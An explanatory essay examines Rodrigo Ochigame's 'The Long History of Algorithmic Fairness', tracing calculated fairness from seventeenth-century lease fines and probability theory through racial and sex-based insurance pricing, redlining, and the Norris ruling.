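# Rodrigo Ochigame's "The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness"

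## What does the essay argue, and where did it come from?

*The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness* is a short essay by Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian and anthropologist of computing, published on 30 January 2020 in the online magazine Phenomenal World. By then, computer scientists had spent most of a decade writing mathematical definitions of fairness for software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job interview or bail. Ochigame argues that people have repeatedly offered calculations as fair answers to political disputes since the seventeenth century, and that these definitions are a recent example. The essay's central case is American insurance. In the 1970s, civil rights and feminist activists accused insurers of discrimination, and the industry responded with a technical definition of fairness under which its prices were already fair.

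Ochigame grew up in Brazil, went to Berkeley to study computer science, and was a doctoral student at MIT when the essay came out. *Searching for multiplicity, in computer science and daily life*, an MIT News profile, quotes their view that "algorithms encode the cultural assumptions of their designers". They now teach at Leiden University and, according to its page *Rodrigo Ochigame*, study how scientists use computational models, especially machine learning.

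Ochigame describes the essay as a set of notes that does not aim to be "exhaustive or completist". They did no archival work for it. Nearly every episode comes from another scholar's book or article, credited in 32 footnotes, so the essay is about as reliable as the historians it draws on. Readers in 2020 had to take the insurance case on trust, because it rested on a book by the historian Caley Horan that had not yet come out. The University of Chicago Press published it in 2021 as *Insurance Era*, with a chapter on "the triumph of actuarial fairness".

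Phenomenal World published the essay as a companion to *Historicizing the Self-Evident* (2020), Jack Gross's interview with Lorraine Daston, a historian of science whose work Ochigame draws on several times. Daston calls her subject "the history of the self-evident", by which she means how a once unthinkable idea becomes one that people cannot imagine being without. Ochigame approaches definitions of fairness in a similar way, but Daston puts more emphasis on a historical break. She told Gross that when an eighteenth-century calculation clashed with the judgment of reasonable people, the calculation had to change, whereas by the late twentieth century psychologists were faulting the people. Ochigame accepts that break but still bases the essay's conclusion on recurrence.

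### From a class reading to an essay

Ochigame developed the argument while working at the MIT Media Lab, which they later criticised in public. They were in Joi Ito's AI ethics group there from about June 2018 to August 2019. In 2018 they wrote a workshop paper with Ito and three others, *Beyond Legitimation*, which Green (2021) cites alongside the essay. Ochigame also circulated a draft of their own, *The Illusion of Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), but never published it under that title.

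The draft's first recorded readers were students in *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in AI*, a course that Ito and the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain taught in spring 2019. The course examined problems such as fairness in three stages, called diagnosis, prognosis and intervention, and Ito and Zittrain assigned the draft for the session on what to do about fairness. Students compared it with a paper by the economist Sendhil Mullainathan and three colleagues, who argue that algorithms make discrimination easier to detect. Mullainathan and Ochigame both came to class. Ito (2019) recalls in *Applied Ethical and Governance Challenges in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the discussion at points became a lively debate.

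Samantha Bates, who wrote the class notes that Ito published, summarises the draft's thesis as the claim that fairness is "irreducible to a mathematical property of algorithms, independent from specific social contexts". In this account, people have tried for centuries to reduce it to one, and each attempt was shaped by its own time. Present-day researchers have inherited concepts from those attempts, including probability, risk and utility, and take them for granted. Ochigame does not cite the draft in the essay, but the two overlap so closely that the essay very probably grew out of it. The main change is that Ochigame shifts the emphasis from whether mathematics can capture fairness to who offers the mathematics and what those people would rather not discuss.

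Ito had meanwhile written about part of this history for a wide audience. His article *Supposedly 'Fair' Algorithms Can Perpetuate Discrimination*, which WIRED had published by 10 February 2019, covers fairness in American insurance and the risk scores that courts use. He based it on Horan's research and credited Ochigame with directing him to her. Ito observes that insurers equated fairness with accuracy, whereas today's computer scientists look for trade-offs between the two, and Ochigame makes almost the same observation in the essay. Ito and Ochigame differ on why the activists lost. Ito holds that it was partly their own mistake, because they disputed particular statistics and not the underlying principle. Ochigame puts more emphasis on the industry, which framed the dispute that way. Both writers drew on Horan, so it is hard to say who influenced whom.

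The collaboration ended in August 2019, when Ochigame left the group immediately after Ito apologised for his ties to the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That December, Ochigame published *The Invention of "Ethical AI"* in The Intercept. They argue that technology companies will accept voluntary principles, or mild laws that require technical adjustments, but will oppose laws that curb or ban a product. They add that research on "fair" algorithms suits the companies because it keeps attention on technical adjustments.

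Ochigame had seen one such case firsthand. In late 2018, staff of the Partnership on AI, a body founded by Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon, drafted a statement for California's Judicial Council about software that scores defendants before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues objected. Their research had led them to oppose the software altogether, and they thought the draft lent it legitimacy by treating its faults as technical problems that better data could fix. Ochigame's account is that of a participant who took a side in the dispute, though Ochigame concedes in it, for instance, that some work on AI ethics is useful and that Cynthia Dwork, lead author of a founding paper on algorithmic fairness, had honest intentions. The essay followed six weeks later, and its closing call for attention to "legally enforceable restrictions" is easier to understand with this episode in mind.

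### The concepts

Ochigame uses "algorithmic fairness" in two senses. The broad sense covers any use of a calculation or fixed procedure to settle a social dispute fairly. An algorithm here is a well-defined procedure that turns inputs into outputs, so a clerk with a printed table can carry one out. The narrow sense is a mathematical criterion of fairness applied to algorithms that sort people by risk, usually considered alongside accuracy or profit. For example, a bank applies such a criterion if it ranks applicants by their chance of default and then adjusts the ranking so that two groups receive loans at the same rate.

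Algorithmic fairness has a short history under the narrow definition, but a long one is nearly guaranteed under the broad definition, since people have used arithmetic to divide things for about as long as they have had arithmetic. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan acknowledges both histories. He dates the movement for algorithmic fairness to a little over a decade before he wrote, and cites Ochigame for the point that the idea is older.

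Risk classification means sorting people into groups by their predicted chance of a loss, default or offence, and treating the groups differently. Such systems are called "actuarial", after the actuaries who calculate risks for insurers. Lenders, police forces and parole boards later adopted the method.

Suppose an insurer covers two groups of equal size. Members of the first cost it an average of $100 a year each, and members of the second $200. Under actuarial fairness, the principle that each person should pay for their own expected risk, the premiums are $100 and $200. Under solidarity, the opposing principle that members of a pool share costs whatever their individual risk, everyone pays $150, so each member of the first group contributes $50 towards the second group's costs. Leaving aside expenses and profit, the insurer collects an average of $150 a person under either rule, which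 covers the claims, so the arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer one.

Competition does give the insurer a reason. If a rival offers the first group cover at $110, that group will leave. The original insurer then keeps only people who cost $200 and pay $150, and loses $50 on each. According to Ito, American insurers refined their classifications after the Second World War to attract the "good risks", which saved on claims and pushed expensive customers onto competitors. In an open market, a solidarity price therefore usually needs support, such as a law or a community that people do not want to leave.

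Actuarial fairness and solidarity are less opposed than their names suggest. *Measuring the right thing* (2025), a paper on how to choose metrics for judging AI systems, distinguishes risk solidarity, where everyone in a group shares risks equally, from chance solidarity, where people with similar risks share the cost of bad luck. An insurer that charges a low-risk group $100 each and a high-risk group $200 each still practises chance solidarity, because everyone in the first group pays $100, including those who never make a claim. Actuarial fairness rules out only sharing costs between people whose risks differ, which is what "solidarity" means in this debate.

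Prices can also fall between the two principles. In the example, premiums of $125 and $175 would be halfway between them. *α-Fair Insurance Pricing* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2026) constructs a family of such prices, in which changing a parameter, α, moves the insurer from one principle to the other while keeping it solvent. Somebody still has to choose α, and Ochigame complains that promoters of formal definitions of fairness tend to pass over choices of that kind.

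### The argument

The pattern Ochigame describes starts with a political conflict. Activists object, say, that the second group in the example pays double. An interested party responds with a calculation and presents the result as inherently fair. The calculation relies on a definition of fairness that covers some issues and omits others. Insurers in the 1970s framed the dispute as being about accurate prediction, which in the example means whether the second group really costs $200. They left aside whether that group should pay more at all, and whether private companies should run insurance this way. The party then tries to get its definition into law, and the people it would affect organise against it. Whoever wins, the next dispute starts with the concepts of the last one already in place, and by now risk and classification seem like neutral tools.

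Ochigame adapts the language of stated and unstated issues from the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who describes fairness, as modern English speakers use the word, in terms of stated and unstated rules that most people in an interaction find reasonable. Wierzbicka's rules can go unstated because people largely share them, while Ochigame's issues go unstated because somebody gains by the silence. Ochigame's claim is much stronger and needs stronger evidence, because every definition omits something. To show that an omission was strategic, a historian has to find people who promoted the definition in order to keep the omitted question from being discussed.

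In Ochigame's account, today's researchers treat fairness and utility as separate aims that often compete, so they openly admit what the insurers denied, that the most profitable prediction may be unfair. Ochigame thinks they still leave out the campaigns for legal limits on actuarial systems and on newer technologies such as facial recognition and automated targeting in drone warfare. The insurers had no criterion of fairness apart from accuracy, so their doctrine counts as algorithmic fairness only in the broad sense. Ochigame needs that broad sense to make the doctrine a forerunner of today's research.

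Ochigame sets out to recount "some past attempts", but ends by generalising that each time, the promoters tried to write their prescriptions into law and affected people organised collective resistance. This pattern fits American insurance closely, but the older cases only loosely. When the early attempts to apply probability to courtroom judgments collapsed, for example, the critics Ochigame describes were other scholars.

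Ochigame sets all this within what they call "racial capitalism". The phrase appears in a heading, in the account of the present "moral crisis" and in the last sentence. Ochigame never defines it but refers the reader to Cedric Robinson's *Black Marxism*. Robinson held that capitalism grew up in a European society that already ranked people by race, and that it continued to profit from such rankings rather than dissolving them. If that is right, racial pricing in insurance is more than a defect in an otherwise neutral forecast. Ochigame supports this reading with two pieces of history. American courts helped to form the modern idea of personal risk in disputes over insurance on enslaved people who revolted at sea, and life insurance corporations began to charge by race in 1881. Ochigame then goes further, writing that racial discrimination has often been the "very motivation" of policies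 that classify by risk, but gives no source for that sentence. This claim is also the hardest to establish, because a company that charges by race may act from prejudice, for profit or for both, and its prices would be the same in each case.

A reader can accept the essay's history without its politics. The essay claims that people offered calculations as fair settlements centuries before computers, and that insurers advertised actuarial fairness to protect themselves. Documents can confirm or correct those claims. But evidence about the seventeenth century can't settle the political claim that societies should now respond with legal restrictions instead of looking for better definitions of fairness. An economist could accept the essay's whole account of the 1970s and still hold that people should pay for their own risk, since a principle may be sound even if an industry promoted it for selfish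 reasons. The politics can also stand without the history. When Ochigame argued in The Intercept against scoring defendants before trial, a main objection was that arrest and conviction records are a poor guide to what people actually do, which doesn't depend on the history of insurance.

The history counts against the defence that a definition of fairness is purely technical and so has no politics to discuss. Ochigame proposes no definition to replace the ones they criticise. In a talk they gave as a doctoral student, described on the Jain Family Institute's page *Rodrigo Ochigame*, they said their hopes were "not for a new model, or a new bureaucratic language".

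## How old is the idea that a calculation can settle what is fair?

Ochigame begins with a dispute over English farmland. In the first decade of the seventeenth century, food cost about five times as much as it had a century earlier, but rents had barely changed because leases ran for decades and tenants considered the old rent customary. The Church of England, a large landlord, made up the loss by charging a lump sum, called a fine, when a tenant took or renewed a lease. There was no agreed way to set fines, and at Durham Cathedral the clergy and their tenants fought over them about every twenty years, sometimes in court.

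In 1626 the Durham officials found a formula that tenants would accept. According to MIT News' *The unexpected origins of a modern finance tool*, tenants paid one year's net value of the land for seven years of lease, and 7.75 years' net value for twenty-one. These prices look inconsistent unless the seven years were added to a lease with fourteen years left, in which case both prices imply an interest rate of about 11.6 per cent.

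The method is discounting. A pound today can earn interest, so a pound due in *t* years is worth only 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* now, where *r* is the interest rate. In 1628 Ambrose Acroyd, a former bursar of Trinity College, Cambridge, published tables so that landlords did not have to do the arithmetic. Conversable Economist's *Net present value solves a landlord tenant bargaining problem 400 years ago* (2024) gives one entry. A person with seven years left on a twenty-one-year annuity of £1 a year would pay £3 5s 11d to restore the full term, which adds fourteen payments of £1. That price implies an interest rate of a little over 11 per cent. At 5 per cent the same extension would have cost about £7. The choice of rate therefore more than halved the price, though the table showed tenants only the prices.

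The historian William Deringer (2024), in *Mr. Aecroid's Tables*, regards such tables as tools of accommodation. The Church could not risk driving people away during the religious conflicts of the time, and a fixed rule reassured tenants and courts that fines were reasonable. But Deringer notes that many holders of church leases were comparatively wealthy and well connected. He suspects that the tables made it respectable to charge by the surveyed profitability of land, and so weakened the protection that custom gave tenants on other estates. He calls calculated fairness "a form of collusion" between some of the interested parties, in a passage quoted by Conversable Economist. He also borrows Ochigame's title to describe the episode. His account supports the essay's point about unstated issues, although he says the harm to other tenants is speculation.

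In 1706, eighty years after the Durham formula, England and Scotland used discounting to negotiate their proposed union. Scots would pay higher taxes after the union, so England offered them compensation in advance, known as the Equivalent. The two sides disputed how much those future taxes were worth in present money, and the English agreed to pay £398,085 10s. Ochigame attributes this trust in arithmetic partly to the lasting influence of Aristotle, who described justice as a kind of proportion, and partly to declining trust in the Church.

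Gottfried Leibniz imagined a formal language so exact that two philosophers who disagreed could sit down at an abacus and say "let us calculate". He hoped it would end moral and religious controversy in general, but Ochigame names no dispute that anyone settled this way. Leibniz was more cautious about a narrower project. In 1703 the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli asked him for legal questions to which probability might apply. Leibniz, an accomplished legal scholar, doubted the project's value and sent none (Kennefick 2025, *Roman Law on the Just Price in Nicolaus Bernoulli’s Mathematics*).

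### Dividing the stakes

Actuaries still calculate premiums from expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The idea goes back to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged in 1654 about how gamblers should divide the stakes of an unfinished game. In Pascal's example, two players stake 32 coins each, and the first to win three rounds takes all 64. Each player has an even chance of winning each round. They stop when one player leads two rounds to one.

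Pascal considers the round they did not play. If the leader had won it, he would have had his three wins and taken all 64 coins. If he had lost it, the score would have been two all, and level players should take back 32 each. The leader is therefore sure of 32 coins. The other 32 depend on a single even-chance round, so the players should split them, 16 each. The leader gets 48 and the opponent 16. In modern notation, the leader's share is ½ × 64 + ½ × 32 = 48. Dividing the stakes in proportion to rounds already won would give 42⅔ and 21⅓, but that rule does not depend on how many rounds each player still needed.

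Christiaan Huygens, who published the first printed textbook of probability in 1657, asked at what price he could fairly sell his place in an unfinished game. *What was fair in actuarial fairness?*, by Heras, Pradier and Teira, reconstructs his argument, which also works with Pascal's numbers. In Pascal's example, the leader gets 64 coins if he wins the next round and 32 if he loses it. Suppose two new players each pay *x* into a pot and play one even round, and the winner takes the pot but gives the loser 32 coins. This game is fair because both play on the same terms. The winner keeps 2*x* − 32, which must equal 64 for a place in this game to be worth the same as the leader's. So *x* is 48, half the sum of 64 and 32. Huygens never has to measure a probability. He halves the sum because there are two players on equal terms, and he takes the fairness of their contract as a premise.

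Both arguments drew on the legal and moral doctrine of the just price, which required each party to a contract to receive as much as they gave. Most scholars considered the market price of ordinary goods to be just. A chance was harder to value, and Kennefick argues that mathematicians first developed probability to solve this problem. Pascal wrote of the "just value" of a player's position.

### Calculation in the courts

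In a legal thesis of 1709, Jacob Bernoulli's nephew Nicolaus tried to bring the new mathematics back to the law. He argued that courts should apply the just price to contracts of chance because it could now be calculated. Italian fathers of the time, for example, could pay a sum at a daughter's birth and receive four or five times as much if she reached sixteen. Bernoulli calculated that the fair multiple was 5.457, so those fathers were getting too little. He reported that nearly all jurists thought the just price should not apply to such contracts, and legislators on the Continent followed their view. The Prussian and French civil codes exempted life annuities from the just price, and the Austrian code of 1811 exempted every contract of chance.

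English judges, who had never adopted the Roman rule, accepted something close to Bernoulli's position. Their rule concerned reversions, which are rights to receive property later, often when a parent dies. In *Gowland v De Faria* (1810), Sir William Grant held that anyone who bought a reversion from an heir had to prove they had paid the full price. Otherwise the court could cancel the sale, even if nobody had been dishonest. *Unfair prices in contracts in English and French law* (Kennefick, 2012) shows that later judges applied the rule severely. One judge cancelled a sale because the price was £30 short of £400, and he thought that a forty-year delay did not bar another claim.

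The rule made sense only if a court could value property when the wait for it depended on how long someone else lived. Ochigame considers it a remarkable case of the law adopting mathematical probability. But Kennefick finds that the judges meant to keep wealth, especially land, within families, so they used the fair price to protect heirs to estates from their own bad bargains. Several judges disliked the rule, and some argued that it hurt the heirs, because buyers offered less for a purchase that a court might undo. Parliament abolished the rule in 1867 without debate.

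The Marquis de Condorcet and Pierre-Simon Laplace wanted to calculate verdicts as well as prices. They treated a witness or a judge as having some chance of being right. If three judges are each right 80 per cent of the time, and err independently, their majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time. A legislator could use such figures to decide how many judges a court needs and how large a majority it should need to convict.

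These probabilities of testimony and judgment lost favour in the early nineteenth century. Some critics doubted their accuracy, and it is hard to measure how often judges are right without a more reliable judge to compare them with. Ochigame, following Daston's history, gives more weight to a deeper objection. The older probabilists relied on associationist psychology, which held that the mind builds beliefs from repeated experiences. On this view, a sensible person's confidence should rise and fall with the frequency of events, so a calculation can replace good judgment. A new generation of social scientists rejected this account of the mind and the simple view of morality that went with it. They thought that weighing evidence took "good sense", which a formula could not supply, though they did not object to mathematics itself. By the middle of the century the topic had disappeared from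 the standard textbooks.

### The age of actuarial fairness

Ochigame introduces actuarial fairness, the principle that each person should pay for their own risk, only in discussing the 1970s. He writes that the insurance industry "disseminated" the concept, which leaves its origin open. Heras and colleagues trace it to sixteenth-century theology. In 1556 the Spanish Dominican Domingo de Soto argued that partners in an uncertain venture should divide gains and losses in proportion to the risks they take, a principle Heras and colleagues call "equality in risk". Soto also used it to distinguish insurance from usury. He thought an insurer could charge for bearing a real risk, but a lender took no risk and so had no claim to interest. Pascal and Huygens later gave the principle a numerical form.

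People came to apply it in two ways. Jean Domat, a French jurist and friend of Pascal, held that a bargain about an uncertain event is fair if both sides are equally ignorant of the outcome. He imagined partners who pay into a common fund that will provide a dowry if any of them has a daughter. The arrangement is fair because they all face the same uncertainty, and nobody needs to know the odds. The Dutch statesman Jan de Witt reasoned similarly when he priced life annuities in 1671. He imagined a contract between a man of 40 and a man of 58. If the older man died within six months, the younger would receive 2,000 florins, but if the younger died first, the older would receive 3,000. De Witt judged that the older man could not call this contract disadvantageous, and inferred that he was one and a half times as likely to die as the younger man.

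In 1693, Edmond Halley used records of deaths in the city of Breslau to calculate that a man of 20 had odds of 100 to 1 of surviving the year, and a man of 50 odds of 38 to 1. On this approach, the mortality table determines the fair price, even if both parties would agree to another.

That would work well if there were only one table, but by 1769 European writers had published many. When Heras and colleagues compared them, they found that life expectancy at age six ranged from 19 to 48 years, and the price of an annuity on a six-year-old differed by as much as 80 per cent. The writers had studied different populations with different methods, and often for different purposes. De Witt, for instance, assumed few deaths among the young. Dutch investors mostly bought annuities on the lives of healthy children, and a government that sold them at prices based on average mortality would have lost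 money.

Better records would have narrowed the range but not solved what philosophers call the reference class problem. A person belongs to many groups at once, by age, health, town and so on, each with its own death rate, and somebody has to decide which group counts. An insurer who defends a price as accurate has therefore already made a choice that the data alone did not determine. This problem has led Heras, Pradier and Teira (2024), in *A Contractarian Approach to Actuarial Fairness*, to defend a modern version of Domat's view, in which any price is fair if both parties agree to it while equally uncertain. They leave it to regulators to decide which facts about a customer an insurer may use.

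Heras and colleagues conclude that the idea of one objective fair price collapsed in the eighteenth-century annuity market. They conjecture that British and American insurers revived it in the nineteenth century, once companies' mortality tables had begun to agree, to market lower prices to healthy customers as a matter of equity. British companies adopted common tables only in the 1880s, and those tables described certain healthy white men.

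By the early twentieth century, regulators were using similar language. In 1909 the Kansas insurance regulator defined a rate as "not unfairly discriminatory" if it treated similar people in the same way, according to Barry and Charpentier's *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (2022). That definition does not specify which similarities matter. The economist Kenneth Arrow was more exact in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care* (1963), calling insurance actuarially fair if the premium equals the average cost the insurer can expect to pay. He used the phrase as a technical benchmark, which a premium can meet without being fair in any wider sense.

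Actuarial fairness therefore predates the 1970s, when insurers may have given it a new political use as a reply to civil rights and feminist activists. But even this use had a precedent, since in 1896 Frederick Hoffman, backed by the insurer Prudential, argued that charging Black and white Americans the same rates would be inequitable. The longer history strengthens Ochigame's claim of continuity, because the industry's principle descends from the calculations described early in the essay. It also makes the principle harder to dismiss as a corporate device, because theologians and jurists had already defended it for their own reasons.

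### Who resisted?

The early episodes give little support to Ochigame's claim that affected people resist each attempt to settle fairness by calculation. Durham's tenants fought over fines before the cathedral adopted its formula, which calmed them. The recorded critics of the rule on reversions were mainly judges.

The essay leaves out a closer case, the Calenberg fund, which was founded in Hannover in 1767 to pay pensions to widows. The fund recruited more than 5,000 married couples and used a mortality table to set their contributions by age. Experts soon warned that it could not meet its promises. In the early 1780s a large group of subscribers refused to pay and hired one of those experts, Johann Nicolaus Tetens, to help them negotiate. Tetens complained that "mere adders-up" had designed the fund when it needed people who knew algebra, and the subscribers said the fund had cheated them.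 Widows who already drew pensions replied that everyone had knowingly entered an uncertain bargain. Heras and colleagues, who take the story from the historian Eve Rosenhaft, report that a committee of Leipzig jurists agreed with the widows, because nobody can know how long a husband will live.

The subscribers were affected people who organised, as in Ochigame's pattern, but they wanted a better calculation, while their opponents denied that a mortality table could settle what was fair. In the essay, organised opposition to risk classification itself first appears a century later, when Black Americans and their allies challenged life insurers that charged different rates by race.

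## How did insurers, lenders and parole boards turn prediction into a standard of fairness?

Ochigame's American history begins four decades before that challenge, in 1841, when the brig *Creole* was carrying 135 enslaved people from Virginia to New Orleans. On the night of 7 November some of them seized the ship. Nineteen took charge and made the crew sail to Nassau in the Bahamas, where British law did not recognise slavery. British soldiers arrested the nineteen, and all but a handful of the other captives went ashore and never returned. The slaveholders claimed on their insurance, and seven of the cases reached the Louisiana Supreme Court.

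According to Ochigame, the court held that the revolt "voided the insurance contract" and based its argument on an early link between freedom, self-ownership and risk. The court's opinion supports neither statement. In *McCargo v. New Orleans Insurance* (1845), Justice Bullard found for the insurer because its policy excluded losses from insurrection, and he held that this exclusion left the rest of the policy in force. The insurer's lawyers had argued that the captives became free in fact by their mutiny and free in law by reaching a British port. Bullard rejected that argument and regarded them as their owners' property while they stayed on board. On the same day, in *McCargo v. Merchants Insurance*, he upheld a verdict against another company, which had insured nineteen people at $800 each. The case involved the same owner, ship and revolt, but this policy did not exclude insurrection.

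Ochigame takes the link between freedom and risk from the historian Jonathan Levy's *Freaks of Fortune* (2012). Until the early nineteenth century, "risk" was a technical term for what merchants bought and sold in marine insurance. Because a slaveholder owned his captives, he also owned the risk of losing them and could insure against it. Free people owned their own risks, and Levy argues that Americans came to see taking on such risks as part of being free. On this reading, the captives who rebelled on the *Creole* regained ownership of their risks along with their freedom.

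The case shows that lawyers in 1845 could connect freedom with risk, but not that the court agreed. It also has little to do with risk classification, since the judges were deciding which event had caused a loss, and nobody had sorted the captives by their chance of rebelling. Jan de Witt and Edmond Halley had priced annuities by age in the seventeenth century without any theory of self-ownership. However, Levy's idea helps explain the moral appeal of actuarial fairness, because people who think a risk belongs to someone may easily conclude that its owner should pay for it.

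### Race and life insurance

In 1875 Prudential began selling small life insurance policies to working-class Americans, and for more than five years it offered Black and white customers the same terms. In *A Simple Act of Justice*, Emily Katzenstein (2019) attributes this to inexperience, since few Black Americans had been able to afford life insurance before. Insurers then found in their own records that Black policyholders died younger on average. In 1881 Prudential cut Black adults' benefits by a third for the same premium, which raised the price of each dollar of cover by half. It also raised the weekly premium for Black infants from three cents to five. Metropolitan, which had been turning Black applicants away, introduced reduced benefits that November.

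In 1884 Julius Chappelle, the only Black member of the Massachusetts House, introduced a bill to forbid racial differences in life insurance. Its opponents cited death rates, and one senator called it a question "not of sentiment, but of business". According to the historian Dan Bouk, whose account Ochigame follows, Chappelle and his allies instead stressed Black Americans' potential to achieve equality in the future. Their argument has a statistical basis as well as a moral one, because a life policy can run for decades, and past deaths are a good guide to future ones only if the conditions that caused them persist.

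The bill passed, and Connecticut copied it in 1887. Rhode Island, Ohio, New York, Michigan, New Jersey and Minnesota passed similar laws by 1895. The Massachusetts insurance commissioner, John Tarbox, complained in 1887 that the law forbade "a proper distinction". He thought equal rates were unjust to white policyholders because they would bear more than their share of the cost. This was an argument for actuarial fairness, though without using the term, and it came nine years before Frederick Hoffman's version.

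Katzenstein finds that the campaigners never disputed that people should pay for their own risk. They objected to using race to measure that risk and to letting companies choose the measures in private. The lawyer T. McCants Stewart, for instance, compared insurers to inns and theatres, which served the public and so had to serve Black customers on equal terms. Katzenstein argues that the campaigners' position left in place a principle under which Black Americans paid for the effects of slavery on their own lives. But the laws went further than their theory and created solidarity in practice, because white policyholders shared the cost of higher Black mortality where companies obeyed them.

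Some insurers that had to charge equal rates limited that effect by discouraging their agents from selling to Black customers. Elsewhere, insurers continued to price by race for decades, though most had removed race from their life tables by the 1950s. Horan's dissertation, *Actuarial Age* (2011), reports the explanation that race had proved an inaccurate predictor. *The Puzzling Persistence of Gender Discrimination in Insurance*, by the sociologist Greta Krippner, puts more weight on pressure from civil rights campaigners, and adds that race was less useful to insurers than sex because racial groups differ so much in size.

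### Redlining

After the Supreme Court ruled in 1944 that federal law could apply to insurers, they lobbied for the McCarran–Ferguson Act of 1945, which returned most regulation to the states. Horan describes how companies then played the states against one another. When Wisconsin passed reforms in 1958, for example, 23 insurers left the state.

Redlining is named after the red lines that companies drew on maps around neighbourhoods they considered too risky to insure. It became a national issue after the riots of the late 1960s, when President Lyndon Johnson appointed a panel to study insurance in the affected cities. The panel surveyed 3,000 homeowners and businesses in six cities and found that 30 per cent of homeowners and 40 per cent of business owners had serious trouble getting insurance. The problem had lasted for years and was as bad in St Louis, which had not had a riot, as in Detroit.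 Banks would not lend on uninsured buildings, so owners could not repair old houses or build new ones.

Congress responded in 1968 with FAIR plans, which offered basic cover to owners whom private companies refused. Their rates averaged 25 per cent above private rates in Minnesota and about 250 per cent above them in New York, where one Brooklyn resident's annual premium rose from $60 to $583. In 1978 the manager of New York's plan defended such prices by saying that "nobody wants to pay for somebody else's insurance". He meant the cost of other people's higher risk, since all insurance shares the cost of bad luck.

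Activists mostly attacked the insurers' measurements. When companies blamed congestion for high car premiums in cities, activists replied that many cars on city streets belonged to suburban commuters. They also called some categories arbitrary and asked for newer data. Horan, like Ito, considers this a strategic mistake because it left the insurers' principle unchallenged. The legal scholar Regina Austin saw the difficulty at the time, arguing in 1983 that nobody could define accuracy without making political choices.

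Racism was sometimes open, too. In a recorded conversation, a sales manager for American Family in Milwaukee told an agent to sell to fewer Black customers because he expected them to stop paying. This lends some support to Ochigame's claim that racial discrimination often motivated risk classification, although the manager gave profit as his reason. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and seven Black homeowners later sued the company, which settled for $16.5 million in 1995 without admitting wrongdoing.

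### The case for pricing by sex

Sex was a fairly new basis for insurance prices. Car insurers adopted it in 1955, and life insurers did so at about the same time. According to Krippner, in *Gendered Market Devices*, life insurers wanted to attract women with a discount, and recovered the cost by charging more for small policies, which women were more likely to buy. Young women also paid less than young men for car insurance. But women paid more for annuities, which provide a lifelong income, and as much as 60 per cent more for health and disability cover. Some of the industry's assumptions were prejudices. One underwriting manual from the early 1970s stated that women worked "not from financial need but for personal convenience".

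Insurers called discrimination "fair" if it followed differences in cost and "unfair" otherwise. State laws used similar language. A New York law of 1899 forbade life insurers to distinguish between people "of the same class and equal expectation of life", but it did not define a class. A company could therefore lawfully charge two customers different prices by putting them in different classes. From the mid-1970s, leading companies defended their classes in the name of "actuarial fairness", as the legal scholar Deborah Dinner notes in a 2022 Jotwell review of Horan's book.

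Insurers had a serious argument for pricing by sex. If women live longer than men, a common annuity price makes men pay part of the cost of women's pensions, and insurers saw no reason why men should. A common price may also put off the customers who cost less to cover, a problem known as adverse selection. Suppose an annuity costs the insurer an average of $90,000 for a man and $110,000 for a woman, and equal numbers of each buy one. A unisex price of $100,000 covers the cost, but if half the men decide not to buy, the average cost rises to about $103,300. The insurer then has to raise the price, which may drive away more men. A law that binds every company stops rivals from attracting men with a lower price, but men can still choose not to buy. The problem is smaller where people have little choice, as with compulsory car insurance or a pension plan that enrols every employee.

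Many women would also have paid more under unisex rates. The American Academy of Actuaries estimated that these rates would add $360 million a year to women's life insurance premiums and $700 million to their car insurance, but save them only $106 million on health and disability cover. Some activists disputed the figures, which also leave out annuities, where women would have gained. Most of the extra cost would have been a transfer to men, who could have paid less for the same cover. Some supporters accepted this, including Johanna Mendelson of the American Association of University Women, who said that women might have to "pay a price for equality".

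### Accuracy or equal treatment?

Horan concludes that feminists, like the campaigners against redlining, lost partly because they argued about accuracy. Feminists asked why women drivers paid less than men before age 25 but not afterwards. They pointed out that the ten largest companies' discounts on life insurance for a 45-year-old woman ranged from 8 to 67 per cent. Insurers could answer such objections by collecting better statistics about women.

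Horan also records one analyst's calculation that about 84 per cent of men who lived past 65 could be matched with a woman who died in the same year. The difference in average lifespan therefore came entirely from the remaining 16 per cent, yet every woman paid for it. A feminist guide from 1977 went further, arguing that no economic reason could justify treating women as a class instead of as individuals. Better data cannot answer that objection, but Horan replies that the objection still left risk classification in place, because insurers who stopped classing a woman by sex would put her in some other class.

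Krippner studied the lawsuits that the National Organization for Women (NOW) brought in the 1980s and 1990s. She agrees that feminists accepted classification, but treats their acceptance as a deliberate legal position. NOW objected only to categories that civil rights law already prohibited elsewhere, such as sex. Insurers tended to interpret this objection as an attack on classification itself.

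In one of those cases, NOW argued that car insurers should charge by the miles people drove. Women drove less on average, and NOW said that sex was only a rough substitute for mileage. The courts rejected the claim and did not recognise low-mileage drivers as a group that could "subsidise" high-mileage ones, although insurers constantly used that word about women and men. Horan's criticism doesn't fully explain this defeat, because NOW had accepted the industry's principle and proposed what it considered a better predictor.

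Krippner's explanation for why insurers classified customers by sex is partly mathematical. An insurer needs enough people in each class to estimate its losses. Five yes-or-no factors produce 32 classes, so 10,000 customers would average about 312 per class. If one factor applies to only a tenth of customers, the 16 classes of people it applies to average about 62 each. Sex divides customers almost in half, and companies could record it cheaply. Insurers said that measuring behaviour would cost more and require intrusive surveillance. These practical reasons for classifying customers by sex have little to do with whether it is fair.

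Horan suggests that feminists could have argued for sharing risks across society instead. Dinner doubts that this was realistic, because feminists were lobbying Congress at the height of the Reagan era.

### Norris and the defeat in Congress

The Supreme Court was more receptive to the argument about individuals. In *Manhart* (1978) it ruled that an employer could not make women pay more than men into a pension plan, and in *Norris* (1983) that an employer could not offer women smaller monthly pensions for the same contributions. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that "even a true generalization about class" could not justify treating people by class, so the insurers' statistics were no defence even if accurate.

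Both rulings applied Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employers, so insurers could still charge a woman more than a man for an annuity she bought directly from them. The rulings did not affect car insurance or individual life policies, and *Norris* applied only to benefits from future contributions.

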